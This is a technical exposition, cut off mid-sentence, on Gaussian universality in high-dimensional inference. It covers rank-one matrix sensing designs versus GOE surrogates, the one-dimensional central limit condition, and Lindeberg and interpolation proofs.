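# Gaussian universality in high-dimensional inference: when a non-Gaussian random design can be replaced by a GOE equivalent

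## Random designs and their Gaussian surrogates

Gaussian universality is a phenomenon in high-dimensional statistics, random matrix theory and statistical physics. An estimation problem has this property when its random, non-Gaussian measurements can be replaced with Gaussian ones of the same mean and covariance without changing the limit of some large-scale quantity, such as the average error, as the dimension grows. This is useful because theorists can often solve the Gaussian problem exactly but have no direct way to solve the original. Universality is always defined for a particular quantity, so two sets of measurements can give the same limit for one quantity and different limits for another.

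### An unknown signal and n measurements

Take a signal θ* made of p unknown numbers, and an experimenter who makes n measurements of it. For measurement i the experimenter knows a random vector x_i, the design vector, and records a number y_i that depends on the signal only through the projection z_i = x_iᵀθ*. The output channel P_out(y | z) is the probability law of the record given the projection:

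y_i ~ P_out( · | x_iᵀθ*),  i = 1, …, n.

This is the generalised linear model. A normal P_out with mean z gives linear regression, and a logistic one gives binary classification. Observing only |z|, without the sign of the projection, gives phase retrieval.

When n and p grow together with n/p tending to a constant, the estimation error tends to a positive number, whereas in classical statistics, with p fixed, it shrinks to zero. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) explain in their review *High-Dimensional Statistics* that if the design entries have variance 1/n, the matrix Σ x_i x_iᵀ stays bounded as n grows, so the data never outweigh the prior and the signal cannot be estimated consistently. The theory aims to compute the limiting error exactly.

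An analyst can attack the problem by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the parameter with the lowest average loss on the samples plus a penalty:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(y_i, x_iᵀθ) + r(θ).

Ridge regression, the Lasso and logistic regression all have this form. A Bayesian analyst instead starts from a prior P_0 and forms the posterior distribution

P(θ | data) = (1/𝒵) P_0(θ) Π P_out(y_i | x_iᵀθ).

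Much of the theory depends on the normalising constant 𝒵. Its averaged logarithm per unknown, (1/p) E log 𝒵, is the free entropy. Up to a sign and a term that depends only on the output channel, the free entropy equals the mutual information per unknown between signal and data, so it measures how informative the measurements are about the signal.

When the analyst's prior and channel are the true ones, the average of the posterior has the smallest mean-squared error of any estimator. That error is the minimum mean-squared error, or MMSE. It has a simple link to the overlap, the normalised inner product q = (1/p) θᵀθ* between the signal and a random draw θ from the posterior. In this matched setting, as Loureiro (2024), in *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning*, sets out, the true signal is statistically interchangeable with a posterior draw (physicists call this the Nishimori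 identity). Expanding the square in E‖θ* − E[θ | data]‖² and using that fact leaves

MMSE = ρ − q,  with ρ = (1/p) E‖θ*‖²,

where q now stands for the average overlap. A channel that loses the sign needs one amendment, because θ* and −θ* then explain the data equally well and the posterior average can collapse to zero. The usual remedy is to measure the error on products of the signal's entries, which are blind to the sign.

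### Matrix sensing and spiked matrices

In matrix sensing the unknown is a symmetric d×d matrix S*, and each measurement uses a known random matrix Φ_μ of the same size:

y_μ = φ(Tr[Φ_μ S*]) + √Δ ε_μ,  μ = 1, …, n,

with φ a fixed function and ε_μ standard Gaussian noise. Xu, Maillard and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*, study this model when S* has rank proportional to d. One of their two main examples uses the rank-one design

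Φ = (x xᵀ − I)/√d,  with x a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions.

The name refers to x xᵀ, and subtracting the identity only centres it. Since Tr[Φ S] = (xᵀS x − Tr S)/√d, measuring a matrix S with this design means evaluating a quadratic form at a random point. A neural network with one hidden layer, squared activations and weight vectors w_1, …, w_m outputs Σ (w_kᵀx)² = xᵀS x, where S = Σ w_k w_kᵀ. Learning the network's input-output function from random inputs is therefore matrix sensing.

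Matrix sensing is also a generalised linear model. The diagonal entries of a symmetric d×d matrix, together with its entries above the diagonal multiplied by √2, form a vector of length p = d(d+1)/2, and Tr[Φ S] is the inner product of the vectors for Φ and S. The natural sampling ratio is n/p for a vector design in p dimensions and α = n/d² for d×d sensing matrices. Because p is close to d²/2, a given α corresponds to n/p ≈ 2α. For example, d = 100 gives 5,050 unknowns, so 10,000 measurements correspond to α = 1 and n/p ≈ 1.98. To obtain the free entropy, the matrix literature also divides log 𝒵 by d² rather than by the number of unknowns, and it defines the signal energy as ρ = lim (1/d) E Tr[S*²].

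The spiked matrix model has no design at all. The experimenter observes every entry of one noisy matrix,

Y = √r S* + W,

where S* has low rank, for instance S* = v vᵀ with v a unit vector, W is symmetric noise, and r sets the signal strength. The number of observations is whatever d dictates, so r plays the part that α plays in sensing. Here universality concerns the noise W, and the rule for choosing its Gaussian stand-in differs from matching the mean and variance when the quantity of interest is the optimal error. The two matrix models are close relatives all the same. Once Xu and colleagues have a Gaussian design, their formula for sensing S* combines a one-dimensional estimation problem with the free entropy of observing √r S* plus Gaussian noise, now with S* of high rank.

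### Matching the first two moments

The Gaussian surrogate of a random design vector x is the Gaussian vector g with the same mean and covariance. The most important surrogate for sensing matrices is the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble. A matrix G from GOE(d) is symmetric, and its entries on and above the diagonal are independent Gaussians with mean zero, variance 1/d off the diagonal and variance 2/d on it. With this scaling, its eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2 as d grows.

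The rank-one design has exactly this covariance, at every d, and one can check it by hand. Its entries are Φ_jk = (x_j x_k − δ_jk)/√d, where δ_jk equals 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise, and the x_j are independent standard Gaussians with E[x_j²] = 1 and E[x_j⁴] = 3. All the entries have mean zero. The variances are

off the diagonal: E[x_j² x_k²]/d = 1/d;

on the diagonal: E[(x_j² − 1)²]/d = (3 − 2 + 1)/d = 2/d.

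Distinct entries are uncorrelated, as in the GOE. If at least one of the two entries lies off the diagonal, their product contains some coordinate to an odd power, so it averages to zero. If both lie on the diagonal, at positions j ≠ k, the factors x_j² − 1 and x_k² − 1 are independent with mean zero, so their product also averages to zero.

In the flattened coordinates, every component has variance 2/d because the off-diagonal entries are scaled by √2. Nguyen, Lu and Sen (2026), in *Quantitative Universality of Approximate Message Passing for Rank-One Quadratic Sensing*, divide by √(d+1) to get a vector with covariance exactly I_p/p. Its coordinates are uncorrelated but strongly dependent, since d Gaussian numbers generate all d(d+1)/2 of them.

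The dependence shows up as soon as one looks past second moments. The product Φ₁₂Φ₂₃Φ₁₃ equals x₁²x₂²x₃²/d^{3/2}, which can never be negative, whereas the same product of GOE entries is as often negative as positive. The eigenvalues look nothing alike either. The matrix Φ has one eigenvalue near √d and d − 1 eigenvalues equal to −1/√d, against the GOE's even spread between −2 and 2. (The sum of the squared eigenvalues has the same average, d + 1, in both cases, as it must, since it involves only variances.)

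A single Φ is therefore easy to distinguish from a GOE matrix. But the signal enters the data only through the projections Tr[Φ_μ S*], and for any fixed S, Tr[ΦS] has mean zero and variance (2/d) Tr[S²] under either design. Whether Tr[ΦS] is also close to Gaussian under the non-Gaussian design depends on S. Most of the theorems assume that it is, uniformly over the allowed S, which is called the one-dimensional CLT condition.

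### What a Gaussian design makes computable

If x is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, then its projections on θ* and on any candidate θ are jointly Gaussian, and their law depends only on three overlaps, θ*ᵀΣθ*, θ*ᵀΣθ and θᵀΣθ. No other design has this property in full. It reduces an average over a high-dimensional vector to an average over two correlated Gaussian variables, leaving only the limiting values of the overlaps to be found. Loureiro uses this step to turn the free entropy of a family of models into an optimisation over six scalars, using the replica method, which is not rigorous in general.

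The Lasso shows what such a calculation delivers. It minimises ½ Σ (y_i − x_iᵀθ)² + λ Σ |θ_j|, a criterion that sets many coefficients to zero. Let the x_i be Gaussian with covariance I_p/n, the noise have variance σ², n/p tend to δ, and the true coefficients be distributed, in the limit, like a random variable B. Bayati and Montanari proved that

(1/p) ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² → E[(η(B + mζ; τm) − B)²],

where ζ is a standard Gaussian and η(u; t) shrinks u towards zero by t, stopping at zero. The numbers m and τ solve

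m² = σ² + (1/δ) E[(η(B + mζ; τm) − B)²],

λ = τm (1 − (1/δ) E[η′(B + mζ; τm)]).

Maleki and colleagues quote the result, but their printed equations omit the noise variance and one factor of 1/δ; the form above is the standard one. The Lasso, which estimates all p coefficients jointly, has the same error as a simpler procedure that observes each coefficient separately with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation m, then shrinks the observation by τm. One can solve the two equations on a laptop to find how the error depends on λ, or how many more samples would halve it.

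Maleki and colleagues describe four rigorous routes to formulas of this kind. Approximate message passing (AMP) is an iterative algorithm with a correction term that makes each iterate look like the signal plus Gaussian noise, and a short recursion called state evolution tracks the noise level. Gaussian comparison inequalities replace an optimisation problem involving a Gaussian matrix with one involving two Gaussian vectors. Leave-one-out arguments remove one sample or one coordinate and measure the change. Interpolation gradually deforms the problem into a solvable one. In their standard forms, the first two rely on the design being Gaussian. If the design instead consists of random signs, or of x xᵀ, a formula derived for a Gaussian one is only a guess until someone proves universality.

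### Which quantities may agree

Theorems in this area differ in what they compare under the real design and its surrogate, and "universality" in a title can refer to any of these comparisons.

| Quantity | What the comparison is about |
|---|---|
| Spectrum | Eigenvalues of the sample covariance (1/n) Σ x_i x_iᵀ, or of an estimated matrix |
| Lowest training loss | The minimum value of the ERM objective |
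| Free entropy | (1/p) E log 𝒵, or (1/d²) E log 𝒵 for matrices |
| MMSE | The error of the posterior average |
| Test error | The expected loss of θ̂ on a fresh sample |
| Law of the estimator | The distribution of θ̂, usually of one projection uᵀθ̂ |
| Path of an algorithm | Overlaps of each iterate with the signal and with earlier iterates |

Agreement on one line of the table does not imply agreement on another. Equal covariance is the weakest starting point. Loureiro defines a Gaussian equivalence principle as agreement of both training and test errors, and notes that this is stronger than equality of the population covariances. Even for ridge regression, a linear method, equivalence also requires (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ to behave alike under both designs, where Σ̂ is the sample covariance.

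The minimum training loss does not determine the test error, because two points can have nearly the same training loss and quite different errors on new data. Saeed and Montanari (2026), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove universality of the minimum training loss under the CLT condition and mild regularity, without assuming convexity. For the test error they need a further condition that rules out such differences. One sufficient condition is a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty, together with convergence of the training and test errors in the Gaussian problem. For models flexible enough to fit their training data perfectly, where such differences do occur, they compare the smallest test error over all near-perfect fits between the original and Gaussian designs.

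Getting from the free entropy to the MMSE takes a further, shorter step. If the analyst receives an additional weak observation of the signal, the MMSE follows from the derivative of the free entropy with respect to the strength of that observation. One therefore has to control the free entropy for a family of slightly altered problems, and its convergence implies convergence of the derivative only where the limit is smooth. Xu and colleagues take this route, so their MMSE theorem excludes a countable set of values of α where the error may jump.

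The free entropy and the MMSE do not determine how a particular algorithm performs. In some problems the best known fast algorithms stop improving well above the optimal error, so knowing the optimum doesn't help predict where they stop. Nguyen and colleagues note that, for the rank-one design, the theorem of Xu and colleagues determines the free entropy and the MMSE but does not compare iterates. They compare the iterates after any fixed number of AMP steps, for a linear channel with Gaussian noise and a class of smooth update rules.

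The law of the estimator needs the most care, and work from 2026 has sharpened the vocabulary. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, separate performance universality, where error measures match those of the Gaussian surrogate, from minimiser universality, where the fitted vector θ̂ is itself asymptotically Gaussian. Between them sits score universality, where the prediction score xᵀθ̂ on a fresh sample is asymptotically Gaussian. (On the training samples the score is usually not Gaussian even for a Gaussian design, because θ̂ depends on them.)

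A small simulation in that paper uses design vectors with 30 independent entries, each with a bimodal distribution. The estimator fits 50 samples with a ridge penalty and a loss that mixes squared and absolute error. With pure squared loss, the Gaussian surrogate predicts the test error correctly, although the histogram of scores is visibly not Gaussian. When the loss includes some absolute error, the surrogate's prediction is off. Squared loss differs because, if y = xᵀθ* + noise, the test error of a given θ̂ is σ² + (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ E[x xᵀ] (θ̂ − θ*), which depends on the fresh sample only through its second moments. Absolute error has no such formula, so the shape of the score distribution matters.

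Minimiser universality requires θ̂ to be Gaussian around its own mean, with its own covariance, but these need not equal the mean and covariance that the surrogate design would produce. Yaakoubi and colleagues assume this property. Louart (2026), in *A Central Limit Theorem for Regularized M-Estimators*, proves a version of it for independent and possibly non-Gaussian samples, a smooth strongly convex loss and a quadratic penalty. In this setting, any fixed projection uᵀθ̂ whose fluctuations do not degenerate becomes normal. The samples must satisfy a Poincaré inequality, meaning that the variance of any smooth function of a sample is at most a constant times the average squared length of its gradient. The theorem's objective also has no labels y_i, so the result does not directly cover the regression problems above.

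Yaakoubi and colleagues assume that θ̂ is Gaussian and that a conjectured extension of the comparison inequalities to non-Gaussian data holds. They then find that the score on a fresh sample x behaves like xᵀμ + s ζ, where μ is the limiting mean of θ̂, s measures the size of its fluctuations, and ζ is an independent standard Gaussian. The fluctuations of θ̂ contribute only the Gaussian term s ζ, so the score is non-Gaussian if the data are non-Gaussian along μ.

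## The one-dimensional central limit condition

A projection θᵀx is a sum of p random terms, and a sum of many small, weakly dependent terms is usually close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual terms. The one-dimensional CLT condition assumes that the projection is close to Gaussian in every direction an estimator might use. The condition has one form for design vectors and another for sensing matrices.

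### The condition for design vectors

Saeed and Montanari attach the condition to a set of directions. Let x be a random design vector in p dimensions and g a Gaussian vector in the same space. A sequence of symmetric convex sets D_p is a domain of Gaussianity for x if, for every bounded Lipschitz function φ,

sup over θ ∈ D_p of | E φ(θᵀx) − E φ(θᵀg) | → 0 as p → ∞.

Symmetric means that D_p contains −θ whenever it contains θ. A Lipschitz function has bounded slope, such as a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a short interval. The average of a ramp approximates the probability of exceeding a threshold, and convergence in distribution is equivalent to all such averages agreeing in the limit. So for a single sequence of directions, the condition is an ordinary central limit theorem.

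The supremum makes the condition uniform over D_p. The error must be small even for the worst direction in D_p, because an estimator's direction may change with p and isn't known in advance. Equivalently, the central limit theorem must hold along every sequence of directions θ_p in D_p.

Since φ is bounded, rare large values hardly affect the comparison. Suppose a projection is standard Gaussian with probability 1 − 1/p, and √p times a standard Gaussian otherwise. It converges in distribution to a standard Gaussian, yet its variance tends to 2. Saeed and Montanari therefore separately assume that projections on allowed directions of at most unit length are subgaussian, meaning that their tails decay at least as fast as those of a Gaussian with some fixed variance. The definition doesn't specify the mean and covariance of g, but under the tail assumption, convergence in distribution implies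 that the mean and variance of θᵀg match those of θᵀx in the limit along every allowed direction θ.

The condition involves only the law of one sample, so it does not depend on the sample size n. It can hold even when x as a whole does not resemble g. For example, a single rank-one matrix is easy to distinguish from a GOE matrix, but the rank-one design still satisfies the condition on a large set of directions.

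A loss usually depends on two projections, θᵀx for the candidate and θ*ᵀx through the label. Saeed and Montanari show that the condition on single projections implies joint Gaussianity of any fixed number K of them, uniformly over D_p. The joint law of K projections is determined by the laws of their linear combinations Σ t_k θ_kᵀx. Because D_p is symmetric and convex, each combination is the projection on one direction in D_p, up to a scale factor. The argument covers θ* only if θ* is also in D_p, which their theorem for labelled data assumes.

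Their proof also uses the symmetry and convexity of D_p to bound how fast the training loss can change between two candidates θ and θ′ in D_p, because these properties imply that (θ − θ′)/2 is in D_p too.

### The condition for sensing matrices

Xu and colleagues fix both the surrogate and the set of directions. Let Φ be the random sensing matrix, let G come from GOE(d), and let B_op(M) be the set of symmetric d×d matrices whose eigenvalues all lie in [−M, M]. The largest absolute eigenvalue is the operator norm, so B_op(M) is a ball in that norm. Their assumption has two parts. The first is that Φ has mean zero and the covariance of the GOE:

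E[Φ_ij Φ_kl] = E[G_ij G_kl] for all i ≤ j and k ≤ l.

The second is that, for every M > 0 and every bounded Lipschitz function ψ,

sup over S ∈ B_op(M) of | E ψ(Tr[ΦS]) − E ψ(Tr[GS]) | → 0 as d → ∞.

They add that one value of M is enough, provided it is large enough for the prior of the signal.

In flattened coordinates this is a special case of the vector definition. Write vec(S) for the flattened form of S. Then x = √(d/2) vec(Φ) has identity covariance. Setting θ = √(2/d) vec(S) gives θᵀx = Tr[ΦS] and

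‖θ‖² = (2/d) Tr[S²] ≤ 2M².

The matrices in B_op(M) thus correspond to a symmetric convex subset of a Euclidean ball of radius √2 M. This subset is much smaller than the ball, and the assumption is that it is a domain of Gaussianity.

For rectangular L×d sensing matrices, Xu and colleagues use a Gaussian matrix with independent entries of variance 1/√(Ld), and they bound the singular values of S by M. (Their printed covariance condition omits the factor 1/√(Ld).)

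### Independent entries: no large coordinate

Let the entries of x be independent draws from one law with mean zero and variance 1. The projection Σ θ_j x_j is close to Gaussian when no single term contributes a fixed share of its variance. Saeed and Montanari accordingly take

D_p = { θ : max_j |θ_j| ≤ α_p and ‖θ‖ ≤ C },

for a constant C and any sequence α_p that tends to zero. The Lindeberg central limit theorem, which allows summands of different sizes, shows that this is a domain of Gaussianity. There is no largest domain of this kind, since a sequence that vanishes more slowly than α_p always gives a bigger one.

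Random signs show how much a large coordinate matters. Their projections are symmetric, so the first sign of non-Gaussian shape is the excess kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. For a sum of signs it equals

−2 Σ θ_j⁴ / (Σ θ_j²)².

If all coordinates of θ are equal, the excess kurtosis of the projection is −2/p, or −0.02 at p = 100. If one coordinate holds half of the squared length and the others share the rest evenly, it tends to −1/2 as p grows. The projection then behaves like (ε + ζ)/√2, where ε is a random sign and ζ an independent standard Gaussian, and its density has a flat top. If θ = (1, 0, …, 0), the projection takes only the values 1 and −1.

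The restriction is needed for every law of the entries except the Gaussian. By Cramér's theorem, a sum of two independent variables is Gaussian only if both of them are, so the weighted sum cannot be Gaussian in the limit if a non-Gaussian entry has a weight that does not vanish.

For correlated designs x = Σ^{1/2} x̄, where x̄ has independent entries, we have θᵀx = (Σ^{1/2}θ)ᵀx̄, so Σ^{1/2}θ rather than θ must have no large coordinate.

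### Rank-one designs: no large eigenvalue

The coordinates of the rank-one design are dependent, so the size of individual coordinates is no longer the right test. The eigenvalues of S take over. Write S = Σ λ_i u_i u_iᵀ with orthonormal eigenvectors u_i, and let x be standard Gaussian. The numbers g_i = u_iᵀx are then independent standard Gaussians, because rotating a standard Gaussian vector does not change its law, and

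Tr[ΦS] = (xᵀS x − Tr S)/√d = (1/√d) Σ λ_i (g_i² − 1).

This is a weighted sum of d independent terms. Each g_i² − 1 has mean 0, variance 2 and third moment 8. Adding up recovers the variance (2/d) Σ λ_i² and gives the skewness

√8 · Σ λ_i³ / (Σ λ_i²)^{3/2}.

The skewness is the third central moment divided by the variance to the power 3/2, and vanishes for a Gaussian.

Because the signal energy ρ is finite, the matrices of interest have Tr[S²] of order d. The identity S = I and the rank-one matrix S = √d u uᵀ, with u a unit vector, both have Tr[S²] = d, so their projections have variance 2. For the identity, the skewness is √(8/d), which is about 0.28 at d = 100 and 0.09 at d = 1,000. For the rank-one matrix, the projection is g² − 1, and its skewness is √8 ≈ 2.83 at every d.

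One test function excludes the matrix √d u uᵀ, which is a pure spectral spike. Let ψ equal 1 below −2, fall linearly to 0 at −1, and equal 0 above −1. The variable g² − 1 is never less than −1, so E ψ(Tr[ΦS]) = 0. Under the GOE the projection is Gaussian with variance 2 and falls below −2 with probability 0.079, so E ψ(Tr[GS]) is at least 0.079 for every d.

Both matrices have Frobenius norm √(Tr[S²]) = √d, so a bound on the Frobenius norm cannot distinguish them. The spike has operator norm √d and the other matrix has operator norm 1, so for any fixed M, the spike lies outside B_op(M) once d > M².

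Other spectra fall between these two. The table gives the skewness and excess kurtosis of the projection for matrices with Tr[S²] = d. For this design, the excess kurtosis is 12 Σ λ_i⁴ / (Σ λ_i²)².

| Eigenvalues of S | Skewness, d = 100 | Skewness, d = 1,000 | Excess kurtosis, d = 100 | Excess kurtosis, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Half +1, half −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
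| One of size √(d/10), the rest equal in size with alternating signs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| √(d/2) and −√(d/2), the rest zero | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| √d, the rest zero | 2.83 | 2.83 | 12 | 12 |

At d = 1,000, a spike with a tenth of the energy gives the same skewness as the identity, and would be hard to notice in a simulation of that size. But the spike's skewness persists as d grows, while the identity's vanishes. Zero skewness alone does not imply that a projection is Gaussian, as the pair of opposite spikes shows. Its projection is √2 times the product of two independent standard Gaussians, which is symmetric but has a sharp peak and heavy tails.

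Low rank alone does not violate the condition. The matrix S = u uᵀ has operator norm 1, and its projection (g² − 1)/√d also has skewness 2.83. But the projection is of order 1/√d, as it is under the GOE, so both averages in the condition tend to ψ(0) and their difference vanishes. The condition fails when a matrix has an eigenvalue of order √d, which is large enough to account for a fixed share of the energy.

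A spike can also pass the test for independent entries. If u = (1, …, 1)/√d, every entry of √d u uᵀ equals 1/√d and no coordinate of the rescaled vector θ exceeds 2/d, but the projection is still g² − 1. Saeed and Montanari give a similar case for neural tangent features, which come from linearising a two-layer network around random weights w_1, …, w_m. The features of an input z are the products σ′(w_jᵀz) z, where σ′ is the derivative of the activation function. The parameters form a d×m matrix T with one column per neuron, and the domain of Gaussianity consists of the T with operator norm at most R/√d, for a constant R. A matrix whose first column has all entries R/√d, and whose other columns are zero, lies outside this domain. Its projection is R ζ σ′(w_1ᵀz), where ζ = (z_1 + … + z_d)/√d is a standard Gaussian almost independent of w_1ᵀz. This projection is not Gaussian because the factor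 σ′(w_1ᵀz) varies in size.

### The proof for rank-one designs

The proof that the rank-one design satisfies the condition is due to Bandeira and Maillard (2025), in *Exact threshold for approximate ellipsoid fitting of random points*, who needed it to study when an ellipsoid can pass through many random points. For any fixed η between 0 and 1/2, they consider the set

A_d = { S : Σ |λ_i|³ ≤ d^{3/2−η} }.

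It is a ball for the norm (Σ|λ_i|³)^{1/3}, and hence symmetric and convex. Their Lemma 4.8 states that the condition holds uniformly over A_d.

The proof compares the weighted sum above with its GOE counterpart. Under the GOE, the projection is Gaussian with the same variance, so we can write it as (1/√d) Σ λ_i z_i, where the z_i are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2. Corresponding terms in the two sums have the same mean and variance, and the proof then uses Lindeberg's exchange argument to replace g_i² − 1 with z_i one index at a time.

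Suppose first that the test function ψ has a bounded third derivative. Expand ψ to second order around the sum of all the other terms. The constant, linear and quadratic parts have the same average before and after the swap, because the swapped terms are independent of the rest and share their first two moments. Only the third-order remainder is left, and it is at most a constant times |λ_i|³/d^{3/2}. Over all d swaps the errors add up to a constant times

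τ = Σ |λ_i|³ / d^{3/2}.

A Lipschitz function need not have a third derivative, so one first smooths it over a width h. Smoothing changes the averages by at most a constant times Lh, where L is the Lipschitz constant, and gives a function whose third derivative is of order L/h². The total error is then of order Lh + Lτ/h². Choosing h = τ^{1/3} balances the two parts, and the result is

| E ψ(Tr[ΦS]) − E ψ(Tr[GS]) | ≤ C L τ^{1/3} ≤ C L d^{−η/3} for every S in A_d.

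The right-hand side does not depend on S, which supplies the uniformity.

A matrix in B_op(M) has Σ|λ_i|³ ≤ M³d, which is below d^{3/2−η} for large d. The operator-norm ball therefore lies inside A_d, so the assumption of Xu and colleagues follows. On that ball the bound shrinks only like d^{−1/6}, which is still 0.1 at d = 1,000,000. The true discrepancy is probably far smaller, since the skewness falls like d^{−1/2}, but the d^{−1/6} rate is fast enough for limit theorems.

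The set A_d is considerably larger than the ball. It contains matrices with a single eigenvalue as large as d^{1/2−η/3}, just short of the order √d at which the condition fails. More generally, if Tr[S²] ≤ Cd then τ ≤ C max_i|λ_i|/√d, so the numbers λ_i/√d have the same role as the coordinates θ_j for independent entries. Bandeira and Maillard still restrict their main results to bounded operator norm, because they need this bound in another step to control how fast the loss varies with S.

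The tails are another difference from the vector setting. For S with operator norm 1, Bandeira and Maillard use the bound

P(|Tr[ΦS]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−C min(t², √d t)),

which is Gaussian up to t of order √d and only exponential beyond that. The projections satisfy the one-dimensional CLT condition but not the subgaussian assumption of Saeed and Montanari, whose theorem therefore does not apply directly.

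The lemma also relies on x being Gaussian in more than the rotation step. If x has independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, the diagonal entries of Φ have variance (E[x_j⁴] − 1)/d, which equals the GOE value 2/d only when E[x_j⁴] = 3. For random signs the fourth moment is 1, so the diagonal of Φ is zero. With S = I, the projection Tr[Φ] = (‖x‖² − d)/√d is then 0, whereas under the GOE it is Gaussian with variance 2. This projection is also 0 when x is uniform on the sphere of radius √d. In both cases the covariance of Φ differs from that of the GOE, whether or not its projections are close to Gaussian.

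### Fixed directions and fitted ones

The condition seems to give a short proof of universality. If projections onto every direction in D_p are nearly Gaussian, and the fitted vector θ̂ lies in D_p, then the training projections x_iᵀθ̂ should be nearly Gaussian too. The average training loss would then depend only on their variance, which is the same for both designs.

Saeed and Montanari point out that this reasoning fails. The condition compares θᵀx with θᵀg for a direction θ chosen independently of x, but θ̂ depends on every training sample, and this dependence does not become negligible in high dimension.

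For example, suppose the data are exactly Gaussian, p exceeds n, the labels are ±1, and θ̂ is the shortest vector that fits all the labels, so that x_iᵀθ̂ = y_i for every i. The projections x_iᵀθ are exactly Gaussian for any θ fixed in advance, but the fitted projections x_iᵀθ̂ on the training samples take only the values ±1.

When the fit is not exact, the limit is less extreme but still usually not Gaussian. For a convex loss ℓ and a quadratic penalty, Saeed and Montanari give it as the law of Prox_{bℓ}(G), where G is a Gaussian variable, b > 0 is a constant, and

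Prox_{bℓ}(u) = argmin over v of { ℓ(v) + (v − u)²/(2b) }

is the proximal operator of the loss. It moves u towards values with lower loss, and b controls how far.

A leave-one-out calculation, which is heuristic in this form, shows where the formula comes from. Let θ̂₋ᵢ be the vector fitted without sample i, and let u_i = x_iᵀθ̂₋ᵢ. This vector is independent of x_i, so the CLT condition applies to it and u_i is approximately Gaussian. Now put sample i back. The fit changes only slightly as a vector, but it changes in a direction aligned with x_i, whose length is about √p, and so the projection x_iᵀθ̂ moves by an amount that does not vanish. The new value v_i settles where the pull of the one extra loss term balances the resistance of all the others:

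v_i = u_i − b ℓ′(v_i).

This is the equation that defines v_i = Prox_{bℓ}(u_i).

For least squares without a penalty, the relation is the familiar identity that the training residual equals the leave-one-out residual multiplied by 1 − h_i, where h_i is the leverage of sample i. For a Gaussian design, h_i is close to p/n, which corresponds to b = (p/n)/(1 − p/n). With n = 2p, the training residuals are therefore about half as large as the leave-one-out residuals. As p/n tends to zero, so does b, and the difference between fixed and fitted directions disappears, as expected from classical statistics.

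Squared loss is also one of the exceptions in which the training projections can stay Gaussian. Its proximal map is linear, v_i = (u_i + b y_i)/(1 + b), so jointly Gaussian u_i and y_i give a Gaussian v_i. The proximal map of absolute loss instead sets the residual to exactly zero whenever |u_i − y_i| ≤ b. An unpenalised least-absolute-deviations fit passes through p of the n data points, so when n = 2p, half of the training residuals are zero, even if the design and the noise are both Gaussian.

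Rigorous versions of these limits exist for Gaussian designs. Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2025), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, study losses that depend on the data through a fixed number of projections. They bound the expected number of local minima with a given empirical distribution of fitted projections and labels. For strictly convex problems, the bound implies that this empirical distribution over the training samples converges to a single law. This limit theorem concerns n projections that all depend on one another through θ̂.

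For a fresh sample x drawn after the fit, θ̂ is a fixed direction once we condition on the training data. Because the condition is uniform over D_p, it applies to θ̂ whichever direction the fit selected, as long as θ̂ lies in D_p. For the vector that fits ±1 labels exactly, the projections of the training samples are all 1 or −1, while those of new samples from the Gaussian design follow a Gaussian law with variance ‖Σ^{1/2}θ̂‖².

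## How the replacement is proved

The one-dimensional CLT condition does not apply directly to a fitted vector, so the proofs work with a single number instead, usually a free entropy. They deform the real design into its Gaussian surrogate and show that this number has the same limit for both designs. The calculation isolates one sample at a time and averages over directions that do not depend on that sample, for which the condition holds.

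### Swapping one sample at a time

Lindeberg's exchange argument, which gave the CLT condition for rank-one designs, works for any function of many independent random objects, not just sums. In matrix sensing, the function is F = (1/d²) log 𝒵, whose average is the free entropy, and the objects are the sensing matrices Φ_1, …, Φ_n. Replacing them one at a time with independent GOE matrices G_1, …, G_n takes n swaps, and the total change in E F is the sum of the changes from each swap.

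Since there are n ≈ αd² swaps, each must change E F by only o(1/d²), an amount that tends to zero even after multiplication by d². With d = 100 and α = 1, 10,000 swaps that each moved E F by 1/d² = 0.0001 in the same direction would change it by 1 in total. Changes of 1/d^{5/2} would instead add up to 0.1, and this total would keep shrinking as d grows.

A crude bound just misses this target. Let ℓ_μ(S) = −log P_out(y_μ | Tr[Φ_μ S]) be the loss of a candidate S on sample μ, and let ⟨·⟩_μ denote the average over the posterior distribution computed from all the other samples. Adding sample μ changes F by exactly

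(1/d²) log ⟨e^{−ℓ_μ(S)}⟩_μ,

which is of order 1/d² under either design. So it is not enough that one sample matters little. The expected logarithms under the two designs must agree in the limit.

When a vector design has independent entries, one can swap a single entry x_ij at a time. This entry affects the loss only through the small term x_ij θ_j, so an expansion in that term again leaves only a third-order remainder. For a bounded loss with three bounded derivatives, the remainders from one row add up to at most a constant times

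(1/p) Σ_j |θ_j|³ ≤ (1/p) max_j |θ_j| · ‖θ‖².

The total over all n rows is of order (n/p) max_j |θ_j| ‖θ‖². It vanishes when no coordinate of θ stays large, the same restriction that defines the domain of Gaussianity for independent entries.

This method fails when the entries are dependent. In the rank-one design, the product Φ₁₂Φ₂₃Φ₁₃ is never negative, so the signs of Φ₁₂ and Φ₂₃ determine the sign of Φ₁₃. Given the other entries, Φ₁₃ does not have mean zero, so the linear terms no longer match. Different samples are still independent, so one can swap a whole row x_i or a whole matrix Φ_μ instead. (Nguyen and colleagues compare AMP iterates rather than free entropies, and replace the design column by column.) But swapping a whole matrix is not a small perturbation. The projection Tr[Φ_μ S] is of order one, so the remainder in a Taylor expansion is too. The CLT condition has to provide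 the missing small factor.

### A continuous path between the designs

Saeed and Montanari change all the rows at once, but gradually, and Xu and colleagues adapt their method to sensing matrices. For each sample, take G from GOE(d), independent of Φ, and let

U(t) = cos(t) Φ + sin(t) G,  0 ≤ t ≤ π/2.

The path starts at Φ and ends at G. Its derivative in t is

Ũ(t) = −sin(t) Φ + cos(t) G.

Write C for the common covariance of the flattened Φ and G. The covariance of U(t) is (cos²t + sin²t) C = C, so it stays constant along the path. The covariance between U(t) and Ũ(t) is

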